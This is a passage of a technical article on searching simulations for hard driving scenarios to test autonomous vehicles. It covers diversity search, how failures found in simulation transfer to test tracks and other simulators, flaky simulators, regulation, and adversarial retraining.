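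Avoidability is therefore better reported as the share of reference-driver rollouts that end safely than as a yes or no. The result also raises the question of whose ability should count. A driving system that crashes here has done nothing unusual by human standards, but a computer can consider ten times as many plans, and this evidence suggests it could prevent a good part of these crashes. Waymo calls ReD careful and competent, but the paper mainly tests whether the model behaves like ordinary participants. That is good evidence of realism, but it doesn't settle whether the same behaviour is a high enough standard for a robotaxi.

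Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so academic testers can score their own scenarios with it. The published simulations assume that the other vehicle doesn't react to the driver, which limits their use for conflicts where both sides adjust.

### Finding different failures

The easiest way to deal with repeated crashes is to sort them afterwards. STRIVE describes each collision by the attacker's direction and heading relative to the tested vehicle. It then sorts the collisions into 10 groups with k-means clustering, which assigns each one to the nearest group centre, and a person labels the groups. Head-on crashes were the most common. When the researchers tried many settings of the rule-based planner, most head-on crashes and crashes from behind occurred under every setting. The planner needed the ability to leave its lane, and changing its settings could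 not make up for the lack of it.

Sorting failures doesn't produce new ones, so in the crosswalk test Corso and colleagues replaced the fixed reward for each failure with a bonus equal to its average distance from the failures already found. To measure the distance between two rollouts, they cut each path into the same number of segments and averaged the distance between matching segments.

| Type of failure | Original reward | Bonus for difference |
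|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car fails to brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Rear car gets too close to the front car | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now pointed to a possible fault in the cars. The other 15 still didn't, probably because distance between paths is a crude measure of how different two scenarios are. If one pedestrian walks up to a stopped car from the left and another from the right, their paths are far apart, but an engineer would count them as one case. Adding the blame rule should help, but the researchers left that to future work.

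Quality-diversity search makes variety part of the goal. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune described in 2015, keeps an archive in the form of a grid. The tester chooses a few measures, such as the angle and time of impact, and divides each into intervals. Every combination of intervals is a cell, and each cell holds one scenario. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

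1. Pick a scenario from the archive and change it slightly.
2. Run it and compute its reward and its measures.
3. Find the cell that matches the measures.
4. Store the new scenario if the cell is empty or if its reward is lower than that of the scenario already there.

The search thus keeps a mild scrape on the left side even if it has already found a hundred violent head-on crashes, because it compares the scrape only with other scrapes on the left. It can also use the scrape as a starting point for finding something worse.

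CaDRE combines this archive with the sampling method of CMA-ES. Its three measures are the average change in the attacker's steering, the time of impact and the angle of impact. These are divided into 10, 20 and 20 intervals, making 4,000 cells. A scenario scores 1 if the attacker hits the tested vehicle, 0 if it hits someone else, and otherwise a value that shrinks with distance. When progress stops, CaDRE restarts from a stored scenario, favouring those with many empty cells around them. The experiment covered three recorded scenes, with each of the five nearest cars used in turn as the attacker. The table gives the average share of cells filled.

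| Method | Turn across traffic | Lane change | U-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 14.0% | 16.2% | 18.8% |
| CMA-ES | 18.2% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| GOOSE | 27.9% | 25.7% | 14.1% |
| SVPG (reinforcement learning that favours variety) | 21.9% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| CaDRE | 56.5% | 54.1% | 54.2% |

Huang and colleagues report that CaDRE achieved up to 158% more coverage than the rival with the best combined score. But its advantage over the rival with the best coverage in each scene was between 87% and 104%, so it filled about twice as many cells. Its scenarios were also more dangerous on average, so it didn't just fill the grid with harmless ones. The special restart rule contributed less consistently, changing the combined score by between −11% and +33% depending on the attacking car and the setting.

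CaDRE needed a test of whether collisions were avoidable, but it has none. The vehicle it tests follows a recorded path and reacts only when another car comes within 5 metres in front. Braking at 7 m/s², it can stop within that distance only from about 8 m/s or less. Many of the archived collisions may therefore reveal only this weakness.

The choice of measures determines which scenarios count as different. CaDRE's grid would separate a crash after 4 seconds from one after 6, but it would put a crash on ice and one on dry asphalt in the same cell if they looked alike from above. Adding friction and grade as measures, with ten intervals each, would separate those two crashes but would expand the archive from 4,000 cells to 400,000. When rollouts take minutes, a tester has time for only about two or three coarse measures.

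### Three meanings of "difficult"

People who search for difficult scenarios may mean that the reward is low, that a competent driver would only just avoid the crash, or that good driving systems pass and bad ones fail. Suppose a tester runs three scenarios on one system of interest, on a reference driver and on groups of strong and weak systems. These numbers are invented:

| Scenario | Reward of the tested system | Reference driver avoids the crash | Strong systems pass | Weak systems pass |
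|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car swerves at the last moment | −20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Car cuts in 8 m ahead | −3 | 20% | 45% | 30% |
| Pedestrian crosses a wet street | −6 | 95% | 90% | 20% |

The swerving car has the lowest reward but gives no information about any system's quality. The cut-in is closest to the limit of what can be avoided, so it suits a team that wants to know how much margin its software has. The wet street is easy for an attentive person but separates the two groups by 70 percentage points, so it would be the best of the three for a benchmark or for deciding whether a new release is ready.

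To find scenarios that separate strong driving systems from weak ones, a search could minimise the weak systems' pass rate minus the strong systems' pass rate. This requires several systems and a prior opinion about which are better, though a company can use its own older releases as the weak group. Ordinary searches probably find such scenarios only by accident, as when AdvSim's attacks on the weakest planner it tested rarely worked against the strongest.

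### How much realism to demand

One reason to require strict realism is that engineers have to spend time examining each failure. Another is that preparing a planner for rare events can make its everyday driving worse, and preparing it for impossible events would bring no benefit. When Rempe and colleagues tuned the rule-based planner on STRIVE's scenarios as well as normal traffic, its collision rate fell from 68.6% to 51.4% in held-out difficult scenes but rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in normal ones. Adding a second group of settings, with a learned switch for dangerous moments, brought the normal rate back to 4.6% and kept most of the gain in difficult scenes, where the rate was 54.3%.

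Improbable events are worth keeping because a large fleet will encounter them. If its vehicles meet ten million pedestrians a day, an event with a probability of one in a billion per encounter happens every 100 days on average. Estimates of p(x) are also least reliable for such events. A model trained on recordings without crashes can't reliably estimate which crashes are likely, which is why STRIVE had to relax its likelihood term for the attacker. A strict threshold on p(x) could therefore remove the cases a tester is looking for.

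The second argument seems stronger for finding faults, provided that testers still reject physically impossible scenarios. They can check with some confidence whether a scenario exceeds limits on speed and tyre force, or has solid objects passing through each other. Likelihood is more useful as a label than as a reason to reject scenarios. If testers record it with each failure, along with the share of reference drivers who avoid that failure, engineers can repair the common and avoidable cases first. They can then revise the order when better traffic data arrives, without repeating the search.

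## Whether failures found in simulation occur on real roads

A scenario can be plausible and avoidable, and its failure can still be the simulator's fault. Let R_real(x) be the reward that the vehicle would earn in scenario x on a real road. The simulator returns

R_sim(x) = R_real(x) + e(x)

where e(x) is the simulator's error. A search lowers R_sim, so it gains as much from a scenario with a large negative error as from one in which the vehicle drives badly.

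Simulator errors can make a search return false collisions even if the errors average zero. Suppose the reward is the distance left between the vehicle and an obstacle when the vehicle stops. The real reward averages 10 metres across scenarios, with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and the simulator adds an independent error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. The search returns a scenario with a simulated reward of −2 metres, meaning the vehicle needed 2 more metres to stop. If the real reward and the error follow normal distributions, the best estimate is that the real vehicle would stop 0.4 metres before the obstacle. Only about 38% of such simulated collisions would happen on a real road. The simulator's error averages about zero in scenarios with a simulated reward near 10 metres, so comparing the simulator with ordinary driving wouldn't reveal the problem.

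Rerunning a scenario averages out random variation, but a simulator error, such as a wrong brake delay, recurs in every run. Simulator errors can also hide real failures by raising the reward, which steers the search away from the scenarios that contain those failures.

| Kind of error | How it can cause a false failure | How it can hide a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle physics | Simulated brakes respond later than real ones | The simulator ignores friction, so the car never skids |
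| Sensor rendering | A synthetic image confuses the object detector | The camera lens is always clean and dry |
| Road users that do not react | A replayed car drives into the stopped vehicle | Every driver obeys the same cautious rule |
| Timing | Messages arrive late because the computer is overloaded | The simulator pauses while a slow planner finishes |

Better graphics help with only one of these. Rahmani and colleagues criticise existing simulators for concentrating on graphical realism. They write that simple driver models reproduce overall traffic patterns but are poor at capturing how much individual drivers vary.

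### From simulation to a test track

The most direct check is to repeat simulated scenarios with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this at GoMentum Station, a closed test site in California. They built a detailed copy of the site in the LGSVL simulator and tested Apollo 3.5, the version also tested with AV-Fuzzer. On the track, the software drove a Lincoln MKZ towards a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

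The car turned right at an intersection while the pedestrian crossed, paused and walked on. The researchers varied when she started, how far she walked before pausing, and how long she paused. A rollout was unsafe if the centre of the car, which is 2.1 metres from the front bumper, came within 2.5 metres of her. The researchers sampled 1,294 scenarios at random, and 2% were unsafe. They chose two unsafe scenarios, three marginal ones and two clearly safe ones to test on the track.

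| Scenario | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.2 m | 2.1, 2.2, 4.0, 6.2 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.9 m | 2.4, 3.2, 1.6, 2.2 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.1 m | 7.2, 7.9 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.8 m | 3.4, 8.0, 14.4, 8.1, 8.5 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.9 m | 1.9, 6.4, 5.7 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.5 m | 2.8, 8.5, 7.9 m | 0 of 3 |
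| Safe 2 | 6.0 m | 6.4, 9.0 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs of scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and one of them ended in a collision. Of the 15 runs of the other scenarios, 14 were safe. If the simulation results were unrelated to the track results, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, though runs of the same scenario aren't fully independent. The simulator clearly helped to find real failures, but it is much less certain how often failures in simulation also occur on the track, since five out of eight is compatible with any true rate between about 24% and 91%.

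The transfer rate might well be lower for a search that minimises the reward. Fremont and colleagues sampled scenarios at random and took their unsafe ones from a region where many neighbouring scenarios also failed. An optimiser that returns only the scenario with the lowest reward is more likely to pick an isolated failure caused by a quirk of the simulator.

The researchers also measured the gap between simulated and real movement. They simulated each of four track runs five more times, using the pedestrian's actual timing. Where they differed most, the car's simulated and real paths were roughly 5 to 11 units apart, on a measure that counts one second of delay the same as one metre of displacement. The repeated simulations differed from each other by only 1 to 4 units. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill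 slope correctly.

Replaying the track data pointed to three kinds of fault in the six unsafe runs. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four other runs, it switched back and forth between yielding and going first. In the remaining run, it predicted that she would walk around the car. The diagnosis covers only the track runs, so the same scenario may have failed for a different reason in simulation. Fixing the simulated fault could therefore leave the real one in place.

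Track tests are slow. About eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day for around 25 runs. At that pace, running all 1,294 scenarios once would have taken another 26 working days.

### The same search in two simulators

When no test track is available, researchers can use a second simulator to check which results depend on the first. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran the same search in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They tested PeVi, which warns a driver about pedestrians but doesn't brake. They used a straight road with one car and one pedestrian to minimize possible sources of difference between the simulators.

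A genetic algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two position coordinates. It minimised three measures at once, including the smallest distance and the lowest time to collision. In each simulator, 40 searches of 150 minutes produced 400 scenarios, all collisions or near misses. The researchers counted a scenario as a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian.

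| | Found in PreScan | Found in Pro-SiVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | 229 | 236 |
| Still violations in the other simulator | 78 (34%) | 212 (90%) |
| No longer even a near miss | 106 | 24 |
| Still a near miss or collision, but PeVi detected the pedestrian | 45 | 0 |

Two-thirds of the violations found in PreScan did not occur in Pro-SiVIC, although the two simulators' totals were similar. This was mostly because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close, which is a difference in simulated motion and has little to do with PeVi. Neither result shows which simulator is right, because the study includes no physical tests.

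The results from the two simulators also suggested different things to repair. Borg and colleagues used decision trees, which split scenarios by simple thresholds, to identify when PeVi fails. In PreScan, most violations occurred when the car was faster than 18.9 metres per second. In Pro-SiVIC, most occurred when the pedestrian walked at an angle above about 100 degrees and faster than 1.2 metres per second. The only pattern common to both was that PeVi missed the pedestrian whenever the car drove at 20 metres per second or more.

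The distance between the pedestrian and PeVi's warning area was the most consistent measure between simulators. Time to collision was the least consistent, changing by more than 3.5 seconds in nearly half of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios when the researchers reran them in PreScan. PeVi's software records 4 seconds whenever the sensor detects nobody, so a small difference in detection changes the score a lot. Borg and colleagues recommend test objectives that depend less on a simulator's internals, which is another reason to prefer plain distances in a reward.

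The experiment also contained a timing error. Pro-SiVIC sent a measurement every 40 milliseconds, but the software that ran PeVi was too slow and lost about one message in five. After each loss, PeVi waited 80 milliseconds, during which a car travelling at 25 metres per second moves 2 metres. The researchers ran every Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times, used the most frequent result, and found that the losses then made no difference. If they had not counted the messages, they could have blamed PeVi for late warnings that the lost messages caused.

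### The same scenario, run twice

A failure found in simulation may not recur even when the same scenario is rerun in the same simulator. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran random scenarios several times each in five test set-ups, three with CARLA and two with BeamNG. The share of scenarios that passed in one run and failed in another ranged from 1% to 74%, depending on the set-up and the safety measure. In one scenario, the car passed a cyclist safely in the first run and hit him in the second, and both runs looked realistic. In another, the car drove normally in one run, but in a later run it left the road, crossed a car park and crashed into a building.

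These differences can distort comparisons between search methods. A scenario that ends in a collision in 10% of its runs has a 65% chance of producing at least one collision in ten runs. Amini and colleagues compared plain random testing with a version that reran each scenario and kept the lowest score. The version with reruns found between 12 and 888 more failures, although both versions proposed scenarios at random. A search method's narrow lead, such as that of CMA-ES over random search in the KING experiment, is therefore weak evidence that it is better unless each method reran its scenarios equally often.

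Results changed least often between repeated runs in the SBFT competition's set-up, which tests only whether a car keeps to its lane. They changed considerably less often for Pylot, a driving system built from separate modules, than for Transfuser, a single network that steers from sensor data. Most testers care about scenarios with other traffic and learned driving systems, and results from these seem to be harder to repeat.

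More recent work also found that repeated runs of the same simulated scenario can give different results. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 standard CARLA scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, a strong research driving system. The number of safety violations changed between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6%), and 46 scenarios had three or more different outcomes. A 2025 workshop paper by the same researchers had reported a share of just over 31%. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator without pedestrians, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave different results, but the driving systems and scenarios also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the simulator alone.

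Driving much more slowly than surrounding traffic counted as a violation, and it varied most between runs, followed by collisions with other vehicles. In one scenario, a car in the next lane sometimes accelerated past TransFuser++ and cut in, causing a severe crash. In other runs, the car was still behind TransFuser++ when it cut in, and the collision was mild enough for TransFuser++ to finish the route.

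Osikowicz and colleagues traced the differences back to the moment two runs first diverged. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, this was within the first three sets of sensor readings, before the driving system had done much. The cause therefore lies mostly in how CARLA starts a scenario, which its developers could presumably fix. The researchers also mention a known fault in the collision detection of the CARLA version they used. A search that minimises collisions would rely on the simulator's collision results without checking them.

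Some variation between runs is desirable, because no two encounters on a real road are identical. If a scenario causes a collision in three runs out of ten, the vehicle may be close to the limit of what it can handle. But variation that comes from start-up order or rounding isn't calibrated to real traffic, so the 30% is not an estimate of how often the vehicle would crash on real roads.

### Small cars on a real track

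In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) avoided the cost of full-size cars by using the Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale electric car with a matching simulator. They tested three neural networks that steer from camera images, on a closed track without traffic. Because the physical car can't measure its position in the lane, the researchers trained another network to estimate it from the camera images. They trained this network on simulated images that they had translated into realistic ones.

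In normal driving, the networks' steering angles did not differ significantly between the simulator and the track, but the car's paths and the networks' uncertainty did. Small steering differences can add up in closed loop, so comparing only individual steering commands would have overstated how well the simulator matched the track.

The researchers then disturbed the camera images in 642 simulations, using general image corruptions and adversarial examples, which are small changes an attacker chooses to mislead a network. Corruptions caused more failures, and more severe ones, on the physical track than in simulation. Adversarial examples caused fewer and less severe failures on the track, and Stocco and colleagues warn that attacks in simulation overestimate the number of real failures.

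Adversarial examples also come from a search for the inputs that a network handles worst, so their poor transfer to the real world is consistent with searches exploiting simulator errors. This is only indirect evidence about traffic scenarios, because an attack on an image depends on tiny details of individual pixels, while a pedestrian walking faster is a large physical change that can be reproduced both in simulation and on real roads.

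### Sorting real failures from simulated ones

The easiest check is to rerun each failing scenario, say ten times, and count how many runs fail. Fremont and colleagues expect scenarios with little variation between runs to be more reproducible on a track. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, since three failures out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. A scenario that fails in 5% of its runs has a 60% chance of passing all ten.

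To save computing time, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a scenario's result would change if it were run again. Their F1 scores were 82%, 85% and 96% in three set-ups. F1 is high only if a classifier flags most of the scenarios whose results change and raises few false alarms. The classifiers did better than a simple check based on two or more runs, but a tester would have to train a new classifier for each combination of simulator and driving system.

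A second simulator may reveal an error that recurs in every run of the first and so can't be found by repeating the test there. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents a method that runs tests in more than one simulator and prioritizes those with the same outcome, on the assumption that agreement makes a result more reliable. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) supports this assumption for lane keeping. Two general-purpose simulators together predicted failures on a digital twin, a detailed simulated copy of a particular vehicle, better than either did alone. The digital twin is also a simulation, so this result is not direct evidence about real roads.

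Agreement between simulators is useful only insofar as they make different mistakes. If both ignore friction, both will show the car coping well with ice. Discarding failures that only one simulator produces may also remove real ones. In Borg and colleagues' experiment, this would have removed 151 of PreScan's 229 violations, and nobody knows how many of those were real. Agreement is therefore better for deciding which failures to examine first than which to delete.

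After these checks, someone still has to review the failures. Zoox's Qi Hommes gave The Robot Report the example of a pedestrian whom the simulation suddenly creates as the vehicle drives past. This looks like a collision but can't happen on a real road, so engineers have to remove such cases. She called the sorting "pretty intense" at Zoox's scale of simulation. Her colleague Yongjoon Lee said Zoox now uses AI to judge which scenarios are relevant, which leaves engineers more time for difficult cases.

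A filter trained to discard pedestrians who suddenly appear may also discard a child who steps out from behind a van, because the two can look the same to the vehicle's sensors. One safeguard is to check whether the simulator created the pedestrian at that moment or she had already been walking behind the van. Another is to have people review a random sample of the discarded cases. If a sample of 200 contains no real failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5% of all discarded cases are real failures. Out of 10,000 discarded cases, that could still mean up to about 150 missed failures.

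Human reviewers make mistakes too. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) notes that experts' verdicts depend on their experience and can be subjective. If two reviewers judge the same sample independently, they can at least measure how often they disagree.

### Failures that no parameter can express

Even with a perfect simulator, a search can find only scenarios that its parameters can describe. If the parameters cover only the speed and position of other road users, a million rollouts will not include a flooded road.

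Two recalls in 2026 involved hazards that a tester could easily leave out of a simulation. According to DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese column about world models and roadworks, Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis in May because some could not avoid flooded stretches of road. In late June it recalled 3,871 because some might enter a closed construction zone on a fast road and continue at high speed.

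The column assumes that such ordinary hazards were part of Waymo's training. The recalls don't establish what Waymo had simulated or what its tests had found. Waymo's World Model demonstrations in February included a flooded cul-de-sac, but they don't show that Waymo had tested the vehicle's response to a flood. The two hazards are still good examples of what a search needs.

A tester can find the flood failure only if the scenario data include the depth and extent of the water. The simulator must also make the water look realistic and affect the vehicle, and the reward must fall when the vehicle drives into deep water. If the reward counts only collisions, a car that drives into a flood on an empty road loses no reward, and the search will move on to other scenarios.

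The construction zone also requires a combination of parameters. DoNews describes two possible causes. The vehicle may not recognise the closure, or it may wrongly prioritise avoiding another hazard. A search that moves cones and signs could find the first problem. The second appears only if the scenario contains a closure and a competing hazard at the same time, such as a truck drifting towards the vehicle's lane. A tester who searches separately over closures on an empty road and trucks on an open one would miss it.

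Testers can look for missing parameters and reward terms without any rollouts. They can take reports of real incidents, including other companies' recalls, and check whether the current parameters could reproduce each incident and whether the reward would drop. If either answer is no, they can add the missing parameter or reward term. This works only for hazards that someone has already encountered, so testers still need to drive on real roads to discover new ones.

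### What regulators ask of simulation

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, allows manufacturers to use simulation as evidence, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or on real roads. The manufacturer must show that the simulator is valid for the scenario concerned and compare its results with physical tests.

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles, is more detailed. It requires an assessment of what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the driving system and its operational design domain. The manufacturer must also estimate the uncertainty of the results and allow for it with safety margins.

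The strength of the evidence from such a comparison depends on which scenarios the manufacturer repeats in physical tests. The simulator in the stopping-distance example would do well on ordinary scenarios, even though most of the 2-metre collisions a search found in it would be false. Fremont and colleagues' mix of unsafe, marginal and safe scenarios is a better model because it tests the simulator where the accuracy of its predictions matters.

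For approval, the more important error is when a vehicle passes a scenario in simulation but fails it in reality. Fremont and colleagues saw this once in 15 track runs, which is consistent with a true rate as high as 32%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a manufacturer would need about 300 track runs without a failure. At the pace of Fremont's crew, those runs would take six full days of driving, plus half a day to set up each new type of scenario.

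## Using the difficult scenarios: retraining and estimating failure rates

Once engineers have confirmed that a failure is real, they can fix hand-written planning code directly. A machine-learned component usually needs more training on data that includes the failing scenario and variants of it. Estimating how often such failures would happen in traffic requires a separate calculation.

### Why too many difficult scenarios can do harm

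Suppose training draws a found scenario with probability m and an ordinary one otherwise. It then tries to raise

(1 − m) · (average reward in ordinary scenarios) + m · (average reward in found scenarios)

If m is very small, the driving system gets too few dangerous cases to learn from, while a large m teaches it behavior suited to a world where danger is common.

In an invented example, a car in the next lane drifts towards the line. In real traffic, one in 10,000 such drifts becomes a dangerous cut-in. The driving system loses 1 point for braking hard and 1,000 for failing to brake for a dangerous cut-in. If it can't tell the drifts apart in time, it loses an average of 0.1 points per drift by never braking and 1 point by always braking, so it does better not to brake. Always braking becomes better once more than one drift in 1,000 is dangerous. If half of the drifts in training become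 dangerous cut-ins, never braking loses an average of 500 points per drift, and the system learns to brake hard every time. On the road, it would then brake needlessly 9,999 times for each dangerous cut-in, and a car behind might hit it.

Engineers can correct for this by weighting each training case by its frequency in traffic divided by its frequency in training. Each cut-in would count 0.0002 times and each harmless drift about twice, which restores the costs of 0.1 and 1. The network still sees enough cut-ins to learn to distinguish them from harmless drifts. Learning this distinction is the better solution because the network can then brake only when necessary. STRIVE's rule-based planner similarly needed separate settings for dangerous moments to avoid extra collisions in normal traffic. Retraining on KING's scenarios alone also reduced collisions at busy intersections that KING had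 not generated, so the harm isn't inevitable.

### Zoox's changing scenario probabilities

A single value of m applies equally to all the scenarios found. The method in Zoox's US patent 12,037,013 (Pasternak and colleagues), which also covers the impact-severity penalty, adjusts scenarios individually. According to the abstract, training assigns a probability to a scenario and varies it as the vehicle's performance in that scenario changes.

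The abstract doesn't state the rule. A simple version would make the probability proportional to the change in the pass rate, in percentage points up or down, plus 5:

| Scenario | Earlier pass rate | Latest pass rate | Change plus 5 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 99% | 99% | 5 | 9% |
| Car cuts in | 40% | 60% | 25 | 45% |
| Oncoming car swerves at the last moment | 0% | 0% | 5 | 9% |
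| Ordinary left turn | 95% | 80% | 20 | 36% |

Training would concentrate on the cut-in, where the vehicle is improving. It would spend little time on the empty road, which the vehicle has mastered, or on the swerving car, which may be impossible to avoid. The left turn would appear more often because the vehicle is getting worse at it, so this rule would also give some protection against losing ordinary driving skills. The added 5 keeps every scenario in use, in case the vehicle starts to improve on one that had seemed hopeless.

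A rule like this is sensitive to chance. If engineers measure a pass rate of 50% from 20 rollouts, the standard error is 11 percentage points, and the difference between two such measurements has a standard error of 16 points. The rule could then favour scenarios whose true pass rate has not changed.

### Closed-loop adversarial training

A fixed collection of failures becomes less useful as the driving system learns to handle them. *CAT* (closed-loop adversarial training; Zhang and Li, 2023) instead generates new scenarios throughout training, starting from recorded drives in the MetaDrive simulator. A motion-prediction network proposes plausible paths for another car. CAT compares these with the paths the driving agent took in its last five rollouts and selects the one that would have hit the agent most often and earliest. The chance that a training scenario contains such an attack rises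 as training goes on.

Zhang and Li report that the trained agent drives more safely in held-out scenarios, both as recorded and with attacks added. However, a gain on attacks from the same generator may only mean that the agent has learned the patterns in that generator's attacks. *SEAL* provides a broader comparison, although it promotes a rival method. It trained agents with attacks from GOOSE, CAT or SEAL, or with none, and tested each agent on all three generators and on two sets of unaltered recordings. One of these sets, called "hard", contains interactions that an automatic score ranked in the top fifth for safety relevance.

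Each cell gives the percentages of rollouts in which the agent reached its destination, crashed, and left the road, in that order. The figures are medians over four training runs, so they don't always add up to 100.

| Test scenarios | Trained without attacks | Trained with CAT | Trained with SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOSE attacks | 41 / 37 / 23 | 35 / 27 / 39 | 44 / 27 / 27 |
| CAT attacks | 32 / 46 / 22 | 32 / 32 / 40 | 42 / 32 / 24 |
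| SEAL attacks | 33 / 50 / 21 | 31 / 34 / 36 | 38 / 36 / 25 |
| Ordinary recordings | 48 / 21 / 28 | 50 / 15 / 36 | 59 / 15 / 27 |
| Hard recordings | 28 / 38 / 33 | 24 / 38 / 37 | 38 / 29 / 33 |

Training with CAT also reduced crashes under attacks from the other two generators. But the agent left the road much more often, so it reached its destination no more often than before under CAT's own attacks and less often under the others. It probably learned to swerve away from other cars even if that meant leaving the road. Crashes did not fall at all on the hard recordings. These results come from a different learning algorithm than CAT's original one, which may explain some of the disagreement with Zhang and Li. Agents trained with GOOSE's attacks did even worse, with a lower success rate in all five tests than agents trained without attacks.

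SEAL tries to make the attacks more useful for training. CAT rewards only collisions and near misses, while SEAL adds two scores for each candidate path:

f_coll = exp(−d_min / 8)
f_diff = 1 − exp(−D / 8)

Here d_min is the smallest distance to the agent in metres, and D is the distance between the agent's positions in two successive rollouts, summed over all time steps. A car that comes within 4 metres of the agent scores 0.61 for closeness. A car that makes the agent swerve or brake enough for D to reach 8 metres scores 0.63 for the difference, even if the two cars never come close. A network predicts both scores, so SEAL doesn't need a rollout for every candidate.

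SEAL's attacking car follows the chosen path until shortly before the moment of greatest risk, when a policy takes over and reacts to the agent with short manoeuvres learned from simulated driving. In one example, the car slows down to let the agent catch up, then moves away just in time to avoid a crash. Agents succeeded in 31.9% of SEAL's attacks and 29.6% of CAT's, so the two were nearly equally difficult, but the average collision speed was 2.95 metres per second with SEAL and 4.14 with CAT. This suggests that agents learn more from realistic attacks than from violent ones. Training worked better when the share of attacks rose gradually.

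SEAL's gain extends to scenarios it did not generate, though it is weaker in some tests. CAT and SEAL choose from paths proposed by the same prediction network, so CAT's attacks are only a partly independent test. GOOSE works differently, and against its attacks SEAL leads training without attacks by only 3 percentage points, about the size of the variation between training runs. The strongest evidence is the gain of about 10 percentage points on both sets of recordings. *SEAL* reports an average improvement of 21.5% relative to the best rival in each test, or about 7 percentage points.

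All of these agents are still poor drivers. On the hard recordings, replaying the human driver's path succeeded in 97% of cases, compared with 38% for the best agent. Part of that gap exists because most of the surrounding traffic also replays its recorded path, which favors the human driver's path. Even so, a large gain for a weak agent doesn't guarantee a gain for a commercial driving system that already handles most of these cases.

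### Retuning a controller with realistic pedestrians

Retraining does not have to involve a neural network. In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control parameter optimisation*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) adjusted a single number in CARLA's rule-based driver, the distance at which it starts an emergency stop.

The simulated pedestrians come from COMMOTIONS, a model of how people perceive traffic, decide to cross and move. It represents differences between individuals and random variation in one person's behaviour. The researchers sampled 100 individuals and placed each at a zebra crossing as a car approached at 30 km/h. For each individual, Bayesian optimisation varied how many seconds away the car was when the pedestrian appeared, between 6 and 18, to minimise post-encroachment time (PET). Eight of the 100 produced a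 PET below 1.5 seconds, the study's safety limit.

The researchers then tuned the braking distance three times, once on the risky cases, once on an equal number of random COMMOTIONS cases, and once on an equal number of cases from an older "jaywalker" model whose pedestrians may dash out, freeze or turn back. Each time, they used Bayesian optimisation to search for the distance that delayed the car least while keeping PET above 1.5 seconds and deceleration below 2.5 m/s². The table shows how each setting performed on the same 100 COMMOTIONS cases.

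| Tuned on | Average PET | Lowest PET | Sudden braking | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Risky COMMOTIONS cases | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random COMMOTIONS cases | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalkers | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

The jaywalker setting, which was trained on exaggerated behaviour, kept every encounter above the safety limit, but the car braked suddenly more than twice as often as with the setting tuned on risky COMMOTIONS cases. The car lost little time with either setting, and the difference was only a fifth of a second per encounter.

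The benefit of searching for risky cases is less clear. Random cases did slightly better on three of the four measures. The search did better only on the lowest PET, which depends on a single encounter out of 100 in a simulation with random variation. The 100 test cases also include the eight used for tuning.

Wang and colleagues tested only the jaywalker setting with a different generator, and it remained safe but was less comfortable. They didn't test the other settings on jaywalkers, so those settings' gain could be specific to COMMOTIONS. A good next experiment would be to run all four settings against recorded pedestrians and a third model.

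### Why a search's failure share is not the risk on the road

A search can find many failures even in a fairly reliable system. In an aviation example, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, tested a neural network that detects runways in camera images. The network missed the runway in 571 (57%) of the 999 simulated approaches their search ran. Yet they estimated that it would miss only 0.58% of approaches drawn from their model of normal flying. At that rate, ordinary sampling would have produced about six misses in 999 approaches.

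The 57% mainly reflects how well the search targeted difficult scenarios. To estimate a failure rate from the search results, the tester has to correct for how much more often each scenario appears in the search than in traffic.

### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the scenario likelihood and q(x) the probability that the test procedure draws scenario x. Let F(x) be 1 if the scenario ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability in traffic is

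P_fail = Σ p(x) · F(x), over all scenarios x

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

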